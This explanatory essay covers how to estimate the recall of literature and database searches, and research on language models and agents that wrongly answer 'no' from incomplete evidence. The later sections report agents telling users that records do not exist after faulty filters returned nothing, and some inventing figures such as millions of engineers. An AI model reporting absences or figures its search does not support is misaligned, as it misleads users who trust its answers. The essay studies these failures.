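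A filter that looks sensible can miss nearly all the relevant documents. In a later paper, *Development of an efficient search filter to retrieve systematic reviews from PubMed*, Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2021) tested title phrases such as "systematic review" on 14,459 articles from Cochrane's database of reviews. The phrases retrieved only 19 articles (0.13%), because the titles of Cochrane reviews don't usually include such phrases. A filter that checked abstracts for words about searching for and selecting studies retrieved 98.9%. An agent that used the title phrases to look for a Cochrane review of some treatment would almost always find nothing, whether or not the review existed.

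### Testing a search on records already known

The traditional way to measure recall is to search by hand. People read every issue of a set of journals and list all the relevant articles. They then run the search on the same journals and divide the number of listed articles it retrieves by the total number on the list. This method assumes that the readers missed nothing and that the search would do equally well on journals they didn't read. It also takes a lot of time.

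Relative recall takes less work to measure because it uses relevant records that other searches have already found. Sampson, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*, tested it on 105 Cochrane reviews, which together included 2,014 trials, 1,456 of them in MEDLINE. They ran three versions of a standard filter for randomized trials and counted how many of the 1,456 each one retrieved. The broadest retrieved 1,422, a relative recall of 0.98, and the narrowest retrieved 1,322, or 0.91.

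These figures are far better than the lawyers', but the task was easier because the filter only has to recognize that an article reports a randomized trial. A reviewer would combine it with terms for the disease and the treatment, each of which can exclude relevant articles. The denominator also leaves out the 558 trials that weren't in MEDLINE. Counting them lowers the broadest filter's recall to about 0.71. Likewise, a record missing from the database an agent searches may still exist elsewhere.

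The method is also partly circular. The study included only reviews that had used the standard filter in their own MEDLINE searches, so a trial that the filter missed could get onto the list only if the reviewers found it some other way, such as through a trial register or another article's references. Most of the reviews did use such sources, which reduces the problem. Still, Sampson and colleagues warn that a search can have high relative recall while its actual recall is close to zero, if all the searches behind the list missed the same records. Blair makes a related complaint about recall studies in general, that the less effort an evaluator puts into finding missed documents, the better the search appears.

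The misses were also spread unevenly across reviews, which the averages don't show. The broadest filter retrieved every trial that MEDLINE held for 86 of the 105 reviews, but missed ten trials in one review. The narrowest missed 23 in one review, and an average recall of 0.91 would have badly misled someone searching on that review's topic.

Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, give a current procedure for relative recall:

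1. Collect relevant studies from sources other than the databases to be searched, such as earlier reviews and expert recommendations.
2. Look up each study in the database by an identifier, such as its DOI.
3. Set aside the studies that the database doesn't contain.
4. Run the search under test.
5. Count how many of the remaining known studies it returns.
6. Divide that count by the number of known studies in the database.

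If the search misses a known study, the searcher can read its abstract to see which term the search lacked, and then revise the search. Known studies are therefore useful even when there are too few to estimate precisely how much the search misses. But once the searcher has revised the search to catch them, a high score on those same studies is only weak evidence that it also catches unknown ones.

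The result depends on how many known studies there are and how typical they are. If a search retrieves all ten of a reviewer's known studies, and those ten are a random sample of the relevant ones, true recall could still be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. If the ten are widely cited studies, recall could be much lower. Lagisz and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective way to tell whether the known studies are representative, and no agreed level of recall at which to stop.

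Few reviewers report running this kind of test. Lagisz and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews from many disciplines and 100 plans for Cochrane reviews, all published in 2022. They found a mention of testing the search against known studies in one of the reviews and one of the plans.

### Comparing two searches

Capture–recapture comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many animals there are when they can't catch them all. It needs no list of known records. Lane and colleagues applied it to articles on critical care medicine in a 2013 paper that Salvador-Oliván and colleagues cite.

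Suppose one search finds 40 relevant tickets, another finds 30, and 24 tickets appear in both sets. The second search found 24 of the first search's 40, which suggests that it finds 60% of relevant tickets. If its 30 tickets are 60% of the total, the total is 50. In general, if the searches find a and b relevant records and have m in common, the estimated total is

N = a × b / m

Here that gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different tickets, so an estimated four appeared in neither search. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 20 tickets in common instead of 24, the estimated total would be 60, and ten would have appeared in neither search.

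The formula assumes that a ticket found by one search is no more likely than any other relevant ticket to turn up in the other search. Two searches by the same person, or the same agent, rarely meet this condition. Suppose there are 100 tickets about data loss, and staff filed half of them under "bug" and half under "incident". If both searches look only at bugs, they can produce the numbers above. The estimate of 50 is then correct for bugs, but the searches have missed 54 tickets instead of four. Even without a shared filter, the formula underestimates the total if some tickets are easier for both searches to find, for example because they are long and use many different words.

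When two searches tend to find different records, the formula overestimates the total instead. For example, if one search mainly covers old tickets and the other mainly covers new ones, few tickets turn up in both. An overestimate at least encourages more searching, whereas a shared blind spot increases the overlap and makes it look as if little is left to find.

### Reading a sample of the excluded records

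The most direct method is to read a random sample of the excluded records, which lawyers call an elusion test. The share of the sample that is relevant, multiplied by the number of excluded records, estimates how many relevant records the search missed. Unlike the other methods, this one doesn't depend on earlier searches, but it does assume that the sample is random and that the reader recognizes a relevant record.

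Suppose a search excludes 100,000 records, and a reader finds nothing relevant in a random sample of 300 of them. If a share x of the excluded records is relevant, the chance of this result is (1 − x)^300. That chance falls to 5% when x is about 1%, so with 95% confidence the share is below 1%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. When a random sample of n records contains no relevant ones, the upper limit on the share is about 3/n.

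One percent of 100,000 records is 1,000, so if the search had retrieved 500 relevant records, its recall could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. Larger samples narrow this range slowly. To be 95% confident that the search missed fewer than ten relevant records, the reader would have to check about 26,000 of the 100,000 and find no relevant ones.

A random sample can make a search look complete when it has missed most of the relevant documents. As a check, Blair and Maron sampled at random from the whole collection and found no missed documents. Yet most requests had between 100 and 200 relevant documents, and the searches had missed about four fifths of them. A random sample of 300 documents would have had a 30% to 55% chance of containing none of the missed ones. The problem grows with the size of the collection. The guidelines for an earlier legal evaluation, from TREC (2007), give the example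 of 7 million documents, of which 700 are relevant. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of the 700.

Assessors' mistakes matter more as relevant documents become rarer. For each request in the 2008 evaluation, Oard and colleagues added 100,000 random documents that none of the competing searches had retrieved. The organizers' figures, based on the few of these that assessors judged, put the relevant share at roughly 1%. More than 5 million documents lay outside the pool of search results, so 1% would mean the searches missed over 50,000 relevant documents per request, compared with an estimated average of about 82,000 inside the pool. But even if the searches had missed nothing, assessors who wrongly marked one irrelevant document in a hundred as relevant would have produced the same 1%.

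Relevant documents were rare, so Blair and Maron sampled where misses were most likely. If a query required terms A, B, C and D, they looked at documents that had A, B and C but not D, then A, B and D but not C, and so on through the groups that had some but not all of the terms. A query with n terms gives 2^n − 2 such groups, or 14 for four terms. In the ticket example, the agent would read bug tickets that don't contain "data loss", and then tickets that contain "data loss" but aren't bugs. A relevant ticket in either group would show that "no" is false.

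If it finds none, the conclusion is weaker, because the method leaves out documents that contain none of the search terms. For example, it would miss a ticket filed under "incident" that reads "my files are gone". The researchers partly dealt with this by adding synonyms to the terms. Blair acknowledges that the method can fail when the original query misses almost everything, which is one reason a search can return nothing.

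### When the search has found nothing

These methods work best when there is plenty to find. An agent whose search returned nothing may not know of any relevant records, which it would need to calculate relative recall. Capture–recapture compares two searches, and if either finds nothing, its formula divides zero by zero. An elusion test is still possible, but it can rule out even one missed record only if someone reads nearly everything the search left out.

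The agent could instead borrow a recall figure from similar questions with known answers. If similar searches usually retrieve 60% of relevant records, the agent can use 60% as a starting value for the detection probability. This assumes that the new question is as easy as the old ones, and the borrowed figures probably make it look easier than it is. Recall is undefined when there are no relevant records, so evaluators drop such cases. Oard and colleagues discarded one request because the assessors found no relevant documents for it. There may have been none, or every search may have missed them. If the searches missed them, the average recall leaves out the kind of failure that leads an agent to conclude wrongly that something does not exist.

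The same caution applies to search queries that language models write for systematic reviews. An evaluator can give a model the question from a published review, run the query it writes, and count how many of the review's included studies come back. The procedure from Lagisz and colleagues works regardless of who wrote the query. But the model may have seen the review's search terms and list of studies in training, which would make its recall higher than on a new question. The evaluator also needs to report how many records the query returned, because a query that matches half the database can have excellent recall but return far more than the agent can read. If the agent then adds conditions to narrow the results, it is using a different query, and the recall measured for the first one no longer applies.

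## Experiments on whether language models notice incomplete evidence

A searcher who knows that a query finds only 60% of relevant records can decline to say that nothing exists. Min and colleagues tested whether language models would do the same, which is a separate question from how well they search. The question set they used, CROWN-QA, applies their rule for when "no" is justified. The evidence never supports the claim in the question, so the model only has to choose between "no" and "unknown".

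The rule has a short formal statement. Let S(q) be the scope of the question q, and let S(E) be the scope of the evidence E. When E contains no support for the claim, "no" is correct only if

E is complete for S(E), and S(q) ⊆ S(E)

The symbol ⊆ means that the evidence's scope includes everything in the question's scope. The comparison depends on what the scope descriptions mean, so a complete list of a conference's 2024 papers can't settle a question about its 2025 papers, however similar the two descriptions look.

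In the earlier example about every track of a conference, the titles stay the same and only the description of their source changes. The answer is "no" if the titles are described as an index of the whole conference, and "unknown" if they are described as the top 20 search results or an index of the main track.

The main part of CROWN-QA has 2,500 pairs of synthetic items like these, on conference papers, student records, grant rules, drug contraindications and legal rules. Both items in a pair have the same question and facts. In one, the evidence is complete and covers the question, so the answer is "no". In the other, the answer is "unknown" because the evidence is partial (in half of the pairs) or complete for the wrong scope (in the other half).

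Min and colleagues report three main measures:

- The over-closure rate is the share of "no" answers among items whose correct answer is "unknown".
- The under-closure rate is the share of "unknown" answers among items whose correct answer is "no".
- Paired sensitivity is the share of pairs in which the model answers both items correctly.

A model that always gives the same answer has a paired sensitivity of zero. One that tosses a coin for each item gets 25%.

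### Results without the rule

The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B (open models with about 9 and 12 billion parameters) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small commercial model from Anthropic). The basic prompt told the model to use only the evidence to judge whether the absence justified a negative answer, but didn't explain the rule. The over-closure rates were 37% for Qwen, 41% for Claude Haiku and 76% for Gemma. Under-closure was less common, at 22%, 12% and 1% respectively. Gemma's paired sensitivity was 23%, slightly lower than coin tosses would score.

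These rates come from 2,500 items for which "no" was always unjustified, so they don't show how often a model makes this mistake in ordinary use. The prompt also raised the issue of whether the evidence was complete, which an agent would have to notice for itself. A manager who asks whether any customer has reported data loss doesn't add that reminder. On the other hand, the basic prompt offered the label "CERTIFIED_NEGATIVE" without defining it, and some of the errors may come from confusion about what it meant.

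The models were better at noticing a scope mismatch, such as an index that covered only the main track, than partial evidence, such as a list that left papers out. Claude Haiku answered "no" to both items in 68% of the pairs with partial evidence, but in 13% of the pairs with a scope mismatch. The figures were 57% and 15% for Qwen, and 98% and 54% for Gemma.

### Inferring completeness from the kind of source

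The items convey how complete the evidence is in four ways:

- an explicit statement, such as "this is the complete list"
- a paraphrase, such as "the official registry of all X"
- the kind of source alone, such as "master index" or "highlights digest"
- a prominent mention of a complete source that doesn't establish that the evidence on display is complete

The models did worst when only the type of source implied that the evidence was incomplete. In one pair of test items, the question is whether MLConf 2025, a fictional conference, published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and both items show the same three titles. One item attributes them to the master index of the proceedings, so the answer is "no", and the other to the highlights digest, so the answer is "unknown". Across the four prompts in the paper's main table, the models were right on 82% to 100% of the items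 whose source implied a complete list, but on only 0% to 28% of those whose source implied a partial one.

A model that always answers "no" gets 100% of the complete-evidence items right, so the high scores on those items are less impressive than they look. Gemma did this under three of the four prompts, scoring 100% on the complete items and 0% on the partial ones. Paired sensitivity, which reveals this problem, never exceeded 18% on these pairs for any model, even with the three further prompts in the paper's appendix.

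Some of those further prompts raised the score on implicitly partial items above 28%. When Qwen had to review its first answer, it got 58% of these items right. But its score on the complete items fell to 54%, and it answered both items correctly in only 14% of pairs. It gave both items the same answer in about 83% of pairs, so it was answering "unknown" more often without getting much better at telling a digest from an index.

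The labels for these items could be disputed. Min and colleagues assigned them when they generated the items and checked a sample by hand, so the scores don't show how often people would treat an "update bulletin" or an "activity feed" as incomplete. But the failure occurred with all four kinds of partial source, including "highlights digest" and "briefing summary", which few readers would mistake for full lists.

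The models could apply the rule when the evidence included an explicit statement of its coverage. With the rule in the prompt and an instruction to reason step by step, they got both items right in 95% to 100% of these pairs. With the same prompt, they got both right in 6% to 15% of the pairs where they had to infer coverage from the kind of source. This matters for agents because a tool may return an activity feed without a note that the feed is incomplete.

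### What different prompts changed

Min and colleagues compared the basic prompt with six others. One stated the rule, and three more each added one thing to it: step-by-step reasoning, an instruction to answer "unknown" when in doubt, or a second call in which the model reviewed its answer. The remaining two had the model fill in a "certificate" stating the scope of the question, what the evidence covered, and whether that coverage was complete for the question. Software then turned the last field into "no" or "unknown". Each cell below gives the over-closure rate, the under-closure rate and the paired sensitivity, in percent.

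| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 37 / 22 / 43 | 41 / 12 / 48 | 76 / 1 / 23 |
| Rule | 27 / 13 / 60 | 13 / 20 / 67 | 45 / 5 / 51 |
| Rule and reasoning | 28 / 4 / 68 | 12 / 8 / 80 | 25 / 5 / 71 |
| Rule and caution | 13 / 31 / 57 | 12 / 22 / 66 | 31 / 7 / 62 |
| Rule and self-check | 9 / 42 / 49 | 17 / 13 / 70 | 52 / 2 / 47 |
| Certificate | 20 / 14 / 66 | 13 / 11 / 76 | 56 / 2 / 43 |
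| Certificate and reasoning | 25 / 4 / 72 | 18 / 7 / 76 | 40 / 2 / 58 |

The paper concludes that prompting moves errors between over-closure and under-closure instead of removing them. Qwen's results with the cautious prompt fit this well. Compared with the rule alone, the cautious prompt halved Qwen's over-closure rate but more than doubled its under-closure rate, and Qwen got fewer pairs right. Self-checking moved errors in different directions for different models. It made Qwen answer "unknown" far more often, while Claude Haiku and Gemma answered "no" more often.

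But combining the rule with reasoning worked better than the conclusion suggests. Gemma's over-closure rate fell from 76% to 25% while its under-closure rate rose by only four percentage points, and its paired sensitivity tripled. All three models got many more pairs right than with the basic prompt. Someone who can change only the prompt should probably start with this combination.

The gains were uneven, however. Adding reasoning to the rule raised Qwen's accuracy by 35 percentage points on partial evidence with an explicit statement, but lowered it by 11 points on scope mismatches and by 4 on implicitly partial evidence. Adding reasoning to the certificate slightly improved Claude Haiku's accuracy on complete evidence, but lowered it by 37 points on partial evidence that came with a distracting mention of a complete source. An average over all items would not show these losses, and an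 agent's work might consist mostly of the kinds of items on which accuracy fell.

For each wrong answer, a script found the first incorrect field in the model's certificate. In 50% of Qwen's errors, 45% of Claude Haiku's and 72% of Gemma's, that field was the description of what the evidence covered. Only 1% of Gemma's errors came from describing both scopes correctly and then drawing the wrong conclusion. These results suggest that the models have more trouble recognizing incomplete evidence than applying the rule to it, although what a model writes in a certificate may not reflect how it reached its answer.

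### Real proceedings and drug labels

The synthetic items share a few sentence patterns, so Min and colleagues also built 533 sets of questions from real documents. They built 266 of these from paper titles in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. Each question was about two collections of papers, and the model saw the full index of both, the full index of one, or a selection of titles from both.

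With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, all three models correctly answered "unknown" at least 94% of the time on the full index of one collection. On the selection of titles, Qwen was right 67% of the time, Claude Haiku 28% and Gemma 3%. In all 15 combinations of model and prompt, the selection was at least as hard as the single collection, which matches the synthetic results.

The effect of a prompt carried over less reliably to the real proceedings. Stating the rule had reduced both of Qwen's error rates on the synthetic items, but here it made Qwen answer "unknown" every time, even when it had both full indexes. With the certificate, Qwen was right at least 92% of the time on each of the three versions, so a small model can sometimes make the distinction. But with the same certificate, Claude Haiku recognized only 12% of the selections as incomplete, and Gemma only 2%.

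The other 267 sets came from DailyMed, a US government site for drug labels. One question was whether the section on warnings and precautions in a label for atropine contained the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model saw the full section, one subsection, or the label's "Highlights", which carry a notice that they don't include all the information needed to use the drug. Even so, Claude Haiku, the commercial model, answered "unknown" for only 19% of the Highlights with the basic prompt and 20% with the rule. Adding reasoning raised this to 85%. Qwen and Gemma were right at least 96% of the time with every prompt.

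### Noticing deleted text

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a different skill in an earlier paper, *AbsenceBench*. They gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests (proposed changes to software). They scored the answers with F1, which is high only if the model lists most of the missing lines and few others.

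The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, and none scored above 40% on pull requests. Finding added lines was much easier. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on pull requests.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which most language models draw on relevant parts of their input, because a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. As evidence, they report that putting the marker "<missing line>" in each gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 67% to 83%. But the marker also showed the model where to look, which would make the task easier whatever the cause.

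A newer model scored almost perfectly on two of the three kinds of document. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write code to rerun AbsenceBench, to test a format for describing evaluations. Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 99% on poems and 100% on numbers, compared with best scores of 87% and 96% in the original tests. On pull requests it scored 23% with a general prompt and 45% with the original paper's prompt. These results aren't directly comparable with the older ones, because the first full run went badly and the researchers repeated it in smaller batches with extra checks. That raised the overall scores from 59% and 71% to 92% and 96%.

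Claude Sonnet 4 scored badly on pull requests because it listed many lines that weren't missing, not because it overlooked deleted ones. It found 93% of the deleted lines with the general prompt and nearly all of them with the original one. But it also wrongly listed an average of about 23 lines per document with the general prompt and 9 with the original one, when fewer than four were missing.

AbsenceBench provides little evidence about whether an agent's "no" is justified, because the model has the complete original, whereas an agent that filtered a ticket table has no list of what the filter removed. A simple program could find the lines deleted in AbsenceBench by comparing the two files, and so could an agent that can run code.

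Models do badly at a related task that is closer to real use, noticing what a clinical note leaves out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave models the transcript of a consultation and a note about it, and asked them to flag mistakes in the note. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by one error and checked whether the model scored the flawed note lower, counting ties as half, so chance is 50%. Across eight reviewer setups, the model did so for 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but for only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

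As with CROWN-QA, many changes to the prompt only made the reviewer more or less willing to object. It did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, so that it was looking for specific facts rather than for gaps in general. Even the version that caught the most omissions flagged only 37% of the notes that had them, along with 6% of correct notes. The main tests used a single model family with little or no room for reasoning, so a stronger reviewer might catch more. A reviewer checking an agent's search would have no equivalent of the transcript unless someone gave it the excluded records.

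A high detection rate can be misleading if a model also reports omissions where there are none. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes tests in which models reviewed lists of acceptable answers with planted errors. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A frontier model seemed much more balanced, and on one type of list it caught 64% of the omissions. But it also proposed additions to 54% of the lists that had no planted error, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Testing models on both complete and incomplete evidence, as Min and colleagues did, helps show whether they can tell the two apart.

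Newer models still overlook absences in images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of an object from each of 452 pictures and asked nine models whether the part was visible. The models noticed that it was missing in 40% to 70% of the pictures, compared with 98% for people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol 47%. The models were right on at least 94% of the unedited pictures, which suggests that they often reported what such objects normally look like. The benchmark tests perception, so it doesn't show how the same models would treat a partial list of titles.

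### From supplied evidence to an agent's own search

The three models tested in CROWN-QA were small, and much stronger ones were available by late 2026. Larger models might make far fewer of these errors, but the size of the difference cannot be estimated from this study. The tested models made the errors often, and people could plausibly choose such models for cheap, routine searches.

Min and colleagues also gave the models the evidence and a description of its source instead of having them search for it, and the models could only answer "no" or "unknown". An agent that doubts its evidence can search again before it answers, so caution is less of a drawback for an agent than the under-closure rates imply.

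Most importantly, none of the models had written a filter. By the formal rule, the agent that searched for "data loss" among bug tickets has a scope mismatch, because its evidence covers only bug tickets and the manager asked about all tickets. The models were relatively good at scope mismatches, and an agent has the text of its own query, where the restriction is plainer than in a phrase like "briefing summary". This is a reason to expect agents to do better than the over-closure rates suggest.

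But in CROWN-QA the wording revealed the mismatch, because the question asked about all tracks and the evidence named only one. An agent that assumes staff file reports of data loss as bugs would see no difference between searching the bugs and searching all the reports. Measuring how often agents make this mistake requires letting them write their own queries, as a later experiment on live commercial databases did.

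## An experiment with agents querying live commercial databases

A commercial people-search service lets its customers filter records by job level. Researchers got 28,417 records when they searched for the level "vp" but none when they searched for "vice_president". When they entered a company-size range in the wrong format, the service ignored that filter and returned 160,884 records. It reported success every time, so an agent that wrote "vice_president" would see no sign of a mistake and could conclude that the database lists no vice presidents.

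The example comes from *SilentProbe* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the closest measurement so far of how agents come to wrongly report that something does not exist after filtering data themselves. In the study, models wrote their own queries to live databases through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program request data from another.

### Telling an empty result from an ignored filter

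To tell a true zero from an unrecognized value, and real matches from an ignored filter, Li and colleagues compared three calls that differed in a single filter. The first call gave the filter a valid value, the second gave it an altered value, and the third left the filter out. The result of the second call then shows what the service did:

| Result with the altered value | What it indicates |
|---|---|
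| An error message | The service rejected the value openly |
| The same as with the valid value | The service recognized the altered value anyway |
| Zero records, though the valid value returned some | The service matched nothing and gave no warning |
| The same as with no filter | The service ignored the filter |
| Anything else | The service probably used some other value instead |

The last three outcomes are silent failures. In the people-search example, the search for "vp" is a positive control. It returned 28,417 records, so the database does list vice presidents, and the zero for "vice_president" must come from the wording.

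The altered values followed fixed rules. The researchers replaced "vp" with "VP", "vps" or "vice_president", for instance, and the size range "51,200" with "51-200".

The comparison fails if the first and third calls return the same records. The filter may make no difference to that query, or the service may always ignore it, and three calls aren't enough to tell which. Li and colleagues therefore excluded 42 of the 135 filters they tested. They excluded another 22 because the service rejected even the supposedly valid value, which left 71 filters from 27 vendors. Services may always ignore some of the 42, so excluding them can only lower the count of silent failures.

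Live data can also change between calls, so Li and colleagues repeated 47 of the original calls and got the same result for 42. They dropped the five endpoints (addresses that each handle one kind of request) where the result had changed. This removed 37 test cases, including 17 they had at first counted as silent failures. One vendor used the same error code for invalid values and for requests sent too quickly, so the researchers waited four seconds between requests and repeated every rejected call to check that the rejection was real.

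The number of records a search returns also affects whether a test can show that a filter does nothing. In a separate test of 19 free-text filters, nine seemed to have no effect whatever the value, but the researchers considered only two of the nine results conclusive. Those two searches returned more than 246 million records each, so a working filter would almost certainly have changed the result. The other seven returned between 2 and 50 records, which a working filter could easily have left unchanged.

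### Rules written only in prose

API documentation usually combines a schema with descriptions. The schema contains rules that software can check, such as a list of allowed values. The descriptions explain parameters (inputs such as filters) in prose, which a model can read but ordinary checking software can't enforce.

Li and colleagues audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 published API documents. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any machine-checkable constraint, 7.5% had a list of allowed values, and 29.4% had neither a constraint nor a description. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one rule appeared only in prose.

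Many parameters, such as a search box for names, need no constraint because they should accept any text. A filter is risky when it accepts only certain words and its documentation lists them only in prose. Such filters made up 0.3% of the parameters in the public documents and 2.4% of those on Monid, the intermediary the researchers used to reach the vendors. The researchers suggest that software that generates documentation from code copies the allowed values into the schema, whereas people who write descriptions for agents tend to put them in a sentence.

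The researchers then scored 219 calls with altered values. They left out the calls in which the service recognized the value anyway. Where the rule appeared only in prose, 44 of the remaining 61 calls failed silently, compared with none of 111 where the schema contained the rule.

The second result mostly reflects Monid's software, which checks each request against the schema before forwarding it and caught 110 of the 111 bad values. Those requests never reached the vendors, so the test doesn't show how the vendors would have handled them. It does show that an intermediary can enforce rules written in a schema, while it forwards requests without checking them against rules written in prose.

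Monid's error messages were also more useful than the vendors'. All 113 of its rejections named the parameter and listed the allowed values, so an agent could correct its query. The vendors' 14 rejections contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so an agent had to guess what to change.

The 44 of 61 figure is not a typical failure rate for prose-only filters. The altered values came from mechanical rules, and some, such as "unspecified_other", are values an agent would be unlikely to write. Three vendors also account for 35 of the 64 silent failures in the paper's breakdown by vendor, which seems to include some cases the headline figure leaves out.

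A separate study, *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026), found silent failures in free scientific databases. The researchers sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count, which was 691 times too large in the worst case. When the researchers misspelled a filter's value instead of its name, three APIs ignored the filter and five others searched for the misspelled value, which usually returned nothing.

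Dip and colleagues count that last behavior as correct, but Li and colleagues count an unexplained zero as a silent failure. Some services return unexplained zeros by design. HL7, which sets standards for health records, says servers should return an empty result for an unknown code and, in general, ignore filters they don't support. Its standard also requires the server to report which filters it used, and requires the program that sent the query to check that report. A service can therefore follow its specification and still return a zero that doesn't justify the answer "no".

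### Twelve models and one filter

Li and colleagues next gave twelve models from eight families short requests, such as finding three people who work in human resources at US companies. The main experiment used one people-search vendor and three of its filters, whose rules were stated only in prose. The descriptions of the email status and seniority filters listed the accepted values. The description of the department filter read "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'," which showed the models only one of at least eighteen accepted values.

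The models failed silently in all 88 attempts at the department requests, but in only 9 of 178 attempts with the other two filters. They handled odd vocabulary well when they could read it. Asked for people with a "verified" email address, they chose the vendor's term "valid" in 23 of 23 attempts, and asked for vice presidents, they chose "executive" in 20 of 22. The department failures didn't vary with the model's family, size or price, and they disappeared when the researchers listed the accepted values in the schema.

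The 88 attempts are less informative than they might seem. The researchers chose departments whose obvious names the filter doesn't accept. It does accept "marketing", the obvious value for the marketing staff they used as a control. The models also tended to write identical queries, and only 44 of the experiment's 815 tool calls were distinct. The result is best understood as a few reasonable words failing repeatedly at one vendor because of one vague description.

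### What the agents told their users

A wrong filter value does little harm if the agent notices the problem or says it is unsure. To see what the agent would tell users, Li and colleagues ran the whole process 192 times, letting the agent search again before answering the question. In 94 of these runs, the agent ended with zero rows.

In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent said that something did not exist when it did, and in 28% (26 runs) it said so without hedging. When asked how many people work in engineering roles at US companies, one of Google's models replied that there are none. Several answers from one model were just "0".

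In 12% of the 94 runs, the agent invented a figure. One of Mistral's models put the number of engineers at five to seven million without mentioning that its search had found nothing. Stronger models may also answer from memory. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rarely answered "unknown" when a search tool returned a refusal instead of results.

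Individual models varied widely around these averages. One model asserted an absence in nine of its ten runs on the trap questions and never hedged. Another invented a figure in eight of its runs, so it produced most of the roughly eleven invented figures (12% of 94). A different selection of twelve models could have given quite different percentages.

Another language model classified the answers. It received the question and the answer but not the query, and its instructions stated that a vocabulary mismatch had caused the search to return no rows. This information may have made it more likely to classify an answer as a false absence. In control runs, where the search returned real rows, the agents did not assert absences, so the 41% doesn't reflect a general tendency to report absences.

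Most of the answers were hedged, and Li and colleagues accept that their data don't support the simple claim that agents blindly report false absences. But some hedged answers were still wrong about the database. One of Anthropic's models wrote that there were no engineering roles at US companies "currently indexed" and added that this probably reflected limitations of the data. The answer was cautious about how many engineers exist, but its claim about the database was almost certainly false, since the database returned more than 42 million people when an agent removed the department filter. It also didn't tell the user the most likely cause, which is that the agent used a word the filter doesn't accept.

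### Why guessing another word failed

In 11 of the 94 runs the agent tried a different value before answering, and none of the 11 found the records it was looking for. The researchers had worked out the department vocabulary by trying many words themselves, which shows what the agents were up against:

| Staff wanted | Values that returned nothing | Nearest value known to work |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | human_resources | hr |
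| Customer service | customer_service | support |
| Information security | information security, security, cybersecurity, infosec | it |
| Engineering | engineering, technical | none found |

Agents looking for security staff tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity" or "infosec". These are synonyms, but the correct filter value was "it", for the broader IT department that includes security staff. An agent that assumes the vendor lists a separate security department can try every name for one without reaching that value, and all of those searches fail because of the same wrong assumption.

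For engineers, even the researchers found no value that worked, though they note that their list may be incomplete because they tested only the words they thought of. If the filter really has no value for engineers, no rewording could have succeeded, and the right answer was that this filter can't pick out engineers. One agent came close to discovering this. It tried "engineering" twice, then removed the filter and received 42,619,384 records, which showed that the database wasn't empty. It then added the filter again with the value "technology". Reporting all 42 million records as engineers would also have been wrong, because that search no longer selected for engineers.

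Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of repair fails "by construction". That is convincing for security staff and perhaps for engineers, but not for every department. "hr" is an obvious thing to try after "human_resources", but none of the retries the paper lists was a search for human resources staff. Eleven retries is also a very small sample. Even if agents recovered in 24% of cases, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no recovery in eleven.

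More generally, agents seldom retried. In 83 of the 94 runs, the agent answered without trying another value, even though the questions gave reason for suspicion.

### When the agent weakens its own request

Li and colleagues repeated the tool-call experiment with two more vendors, and neither produced any silent empty results. One offered synthetic voices and had a language filter whose description listed no values. This omission did no harm because the models could guess the values. Full language names returned nothing, but every model wrote "en", "es" or "fr", because these codes belong to a widely known international standard.

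The other vendor listed cars for sale and described its condition filter as "Vehicle condition: used or new." The filter also accepts "cpo", for certified pre-owned cars, which are used cars that a manufacturer or dealer has inspected and guaranteed. When the researchers asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in 23 of 23 attempts. They received 21 plausible listings, but for the wrong search. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade, in which the agent weakens the request to the closest one that the documented vocabulary can express.

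The two descriptions led to different mistakes. "E.g. 'executive'" can lead a model to make up similar values, which the service may not accept. "Used or new" looks like a complete list, so the models chose only from those two values and got results that were too broad.

A semantic downgrade can lead an agent to conclude that something doesn't exist even though its search returned results. Suppose a buyer asks whether any certified pre-owned cars are for sale nearby. An agent that searches for used cars, reads the first 21 listings and sees none described as certified might answer "no", even if the filter "cpo" would have returned several. That answer would be more persuasive than one based on zero rows, because the agent could cite real listings.

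The comparison of three calls can't detect this failure because "used" is a valid value, the service applies it correctly, and the results differ from those without the filter. The error is that the query doesn't match the user's question, so a checker has to know what the user asked for.

### How far the figures carry

The 41% applies only to runs in which the agent had already received zero rows, and the researchers had chosen most of the questions because the obvious word would fail. It is not the rate at which agents report false absences in ordinary work, which would also depend on how often agents encounter such filters and how often their first word is wrong.

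The questions were easier than real ones in one respect, because any of these models already knew that US companies employ engineers. If an agent is 99.99% sure that a database of working people includes some engineers, and its search had a 95% chance of finding them if they were there, an empty result should still leave it 99.8% sure. "No" was therefore a poor answer even for an agent that trusted its filter. When a manager asks whether any customer has reported data loss, either answer is plausible. Agents might hedge less on questions like that, although SilentProbe didn't test this.

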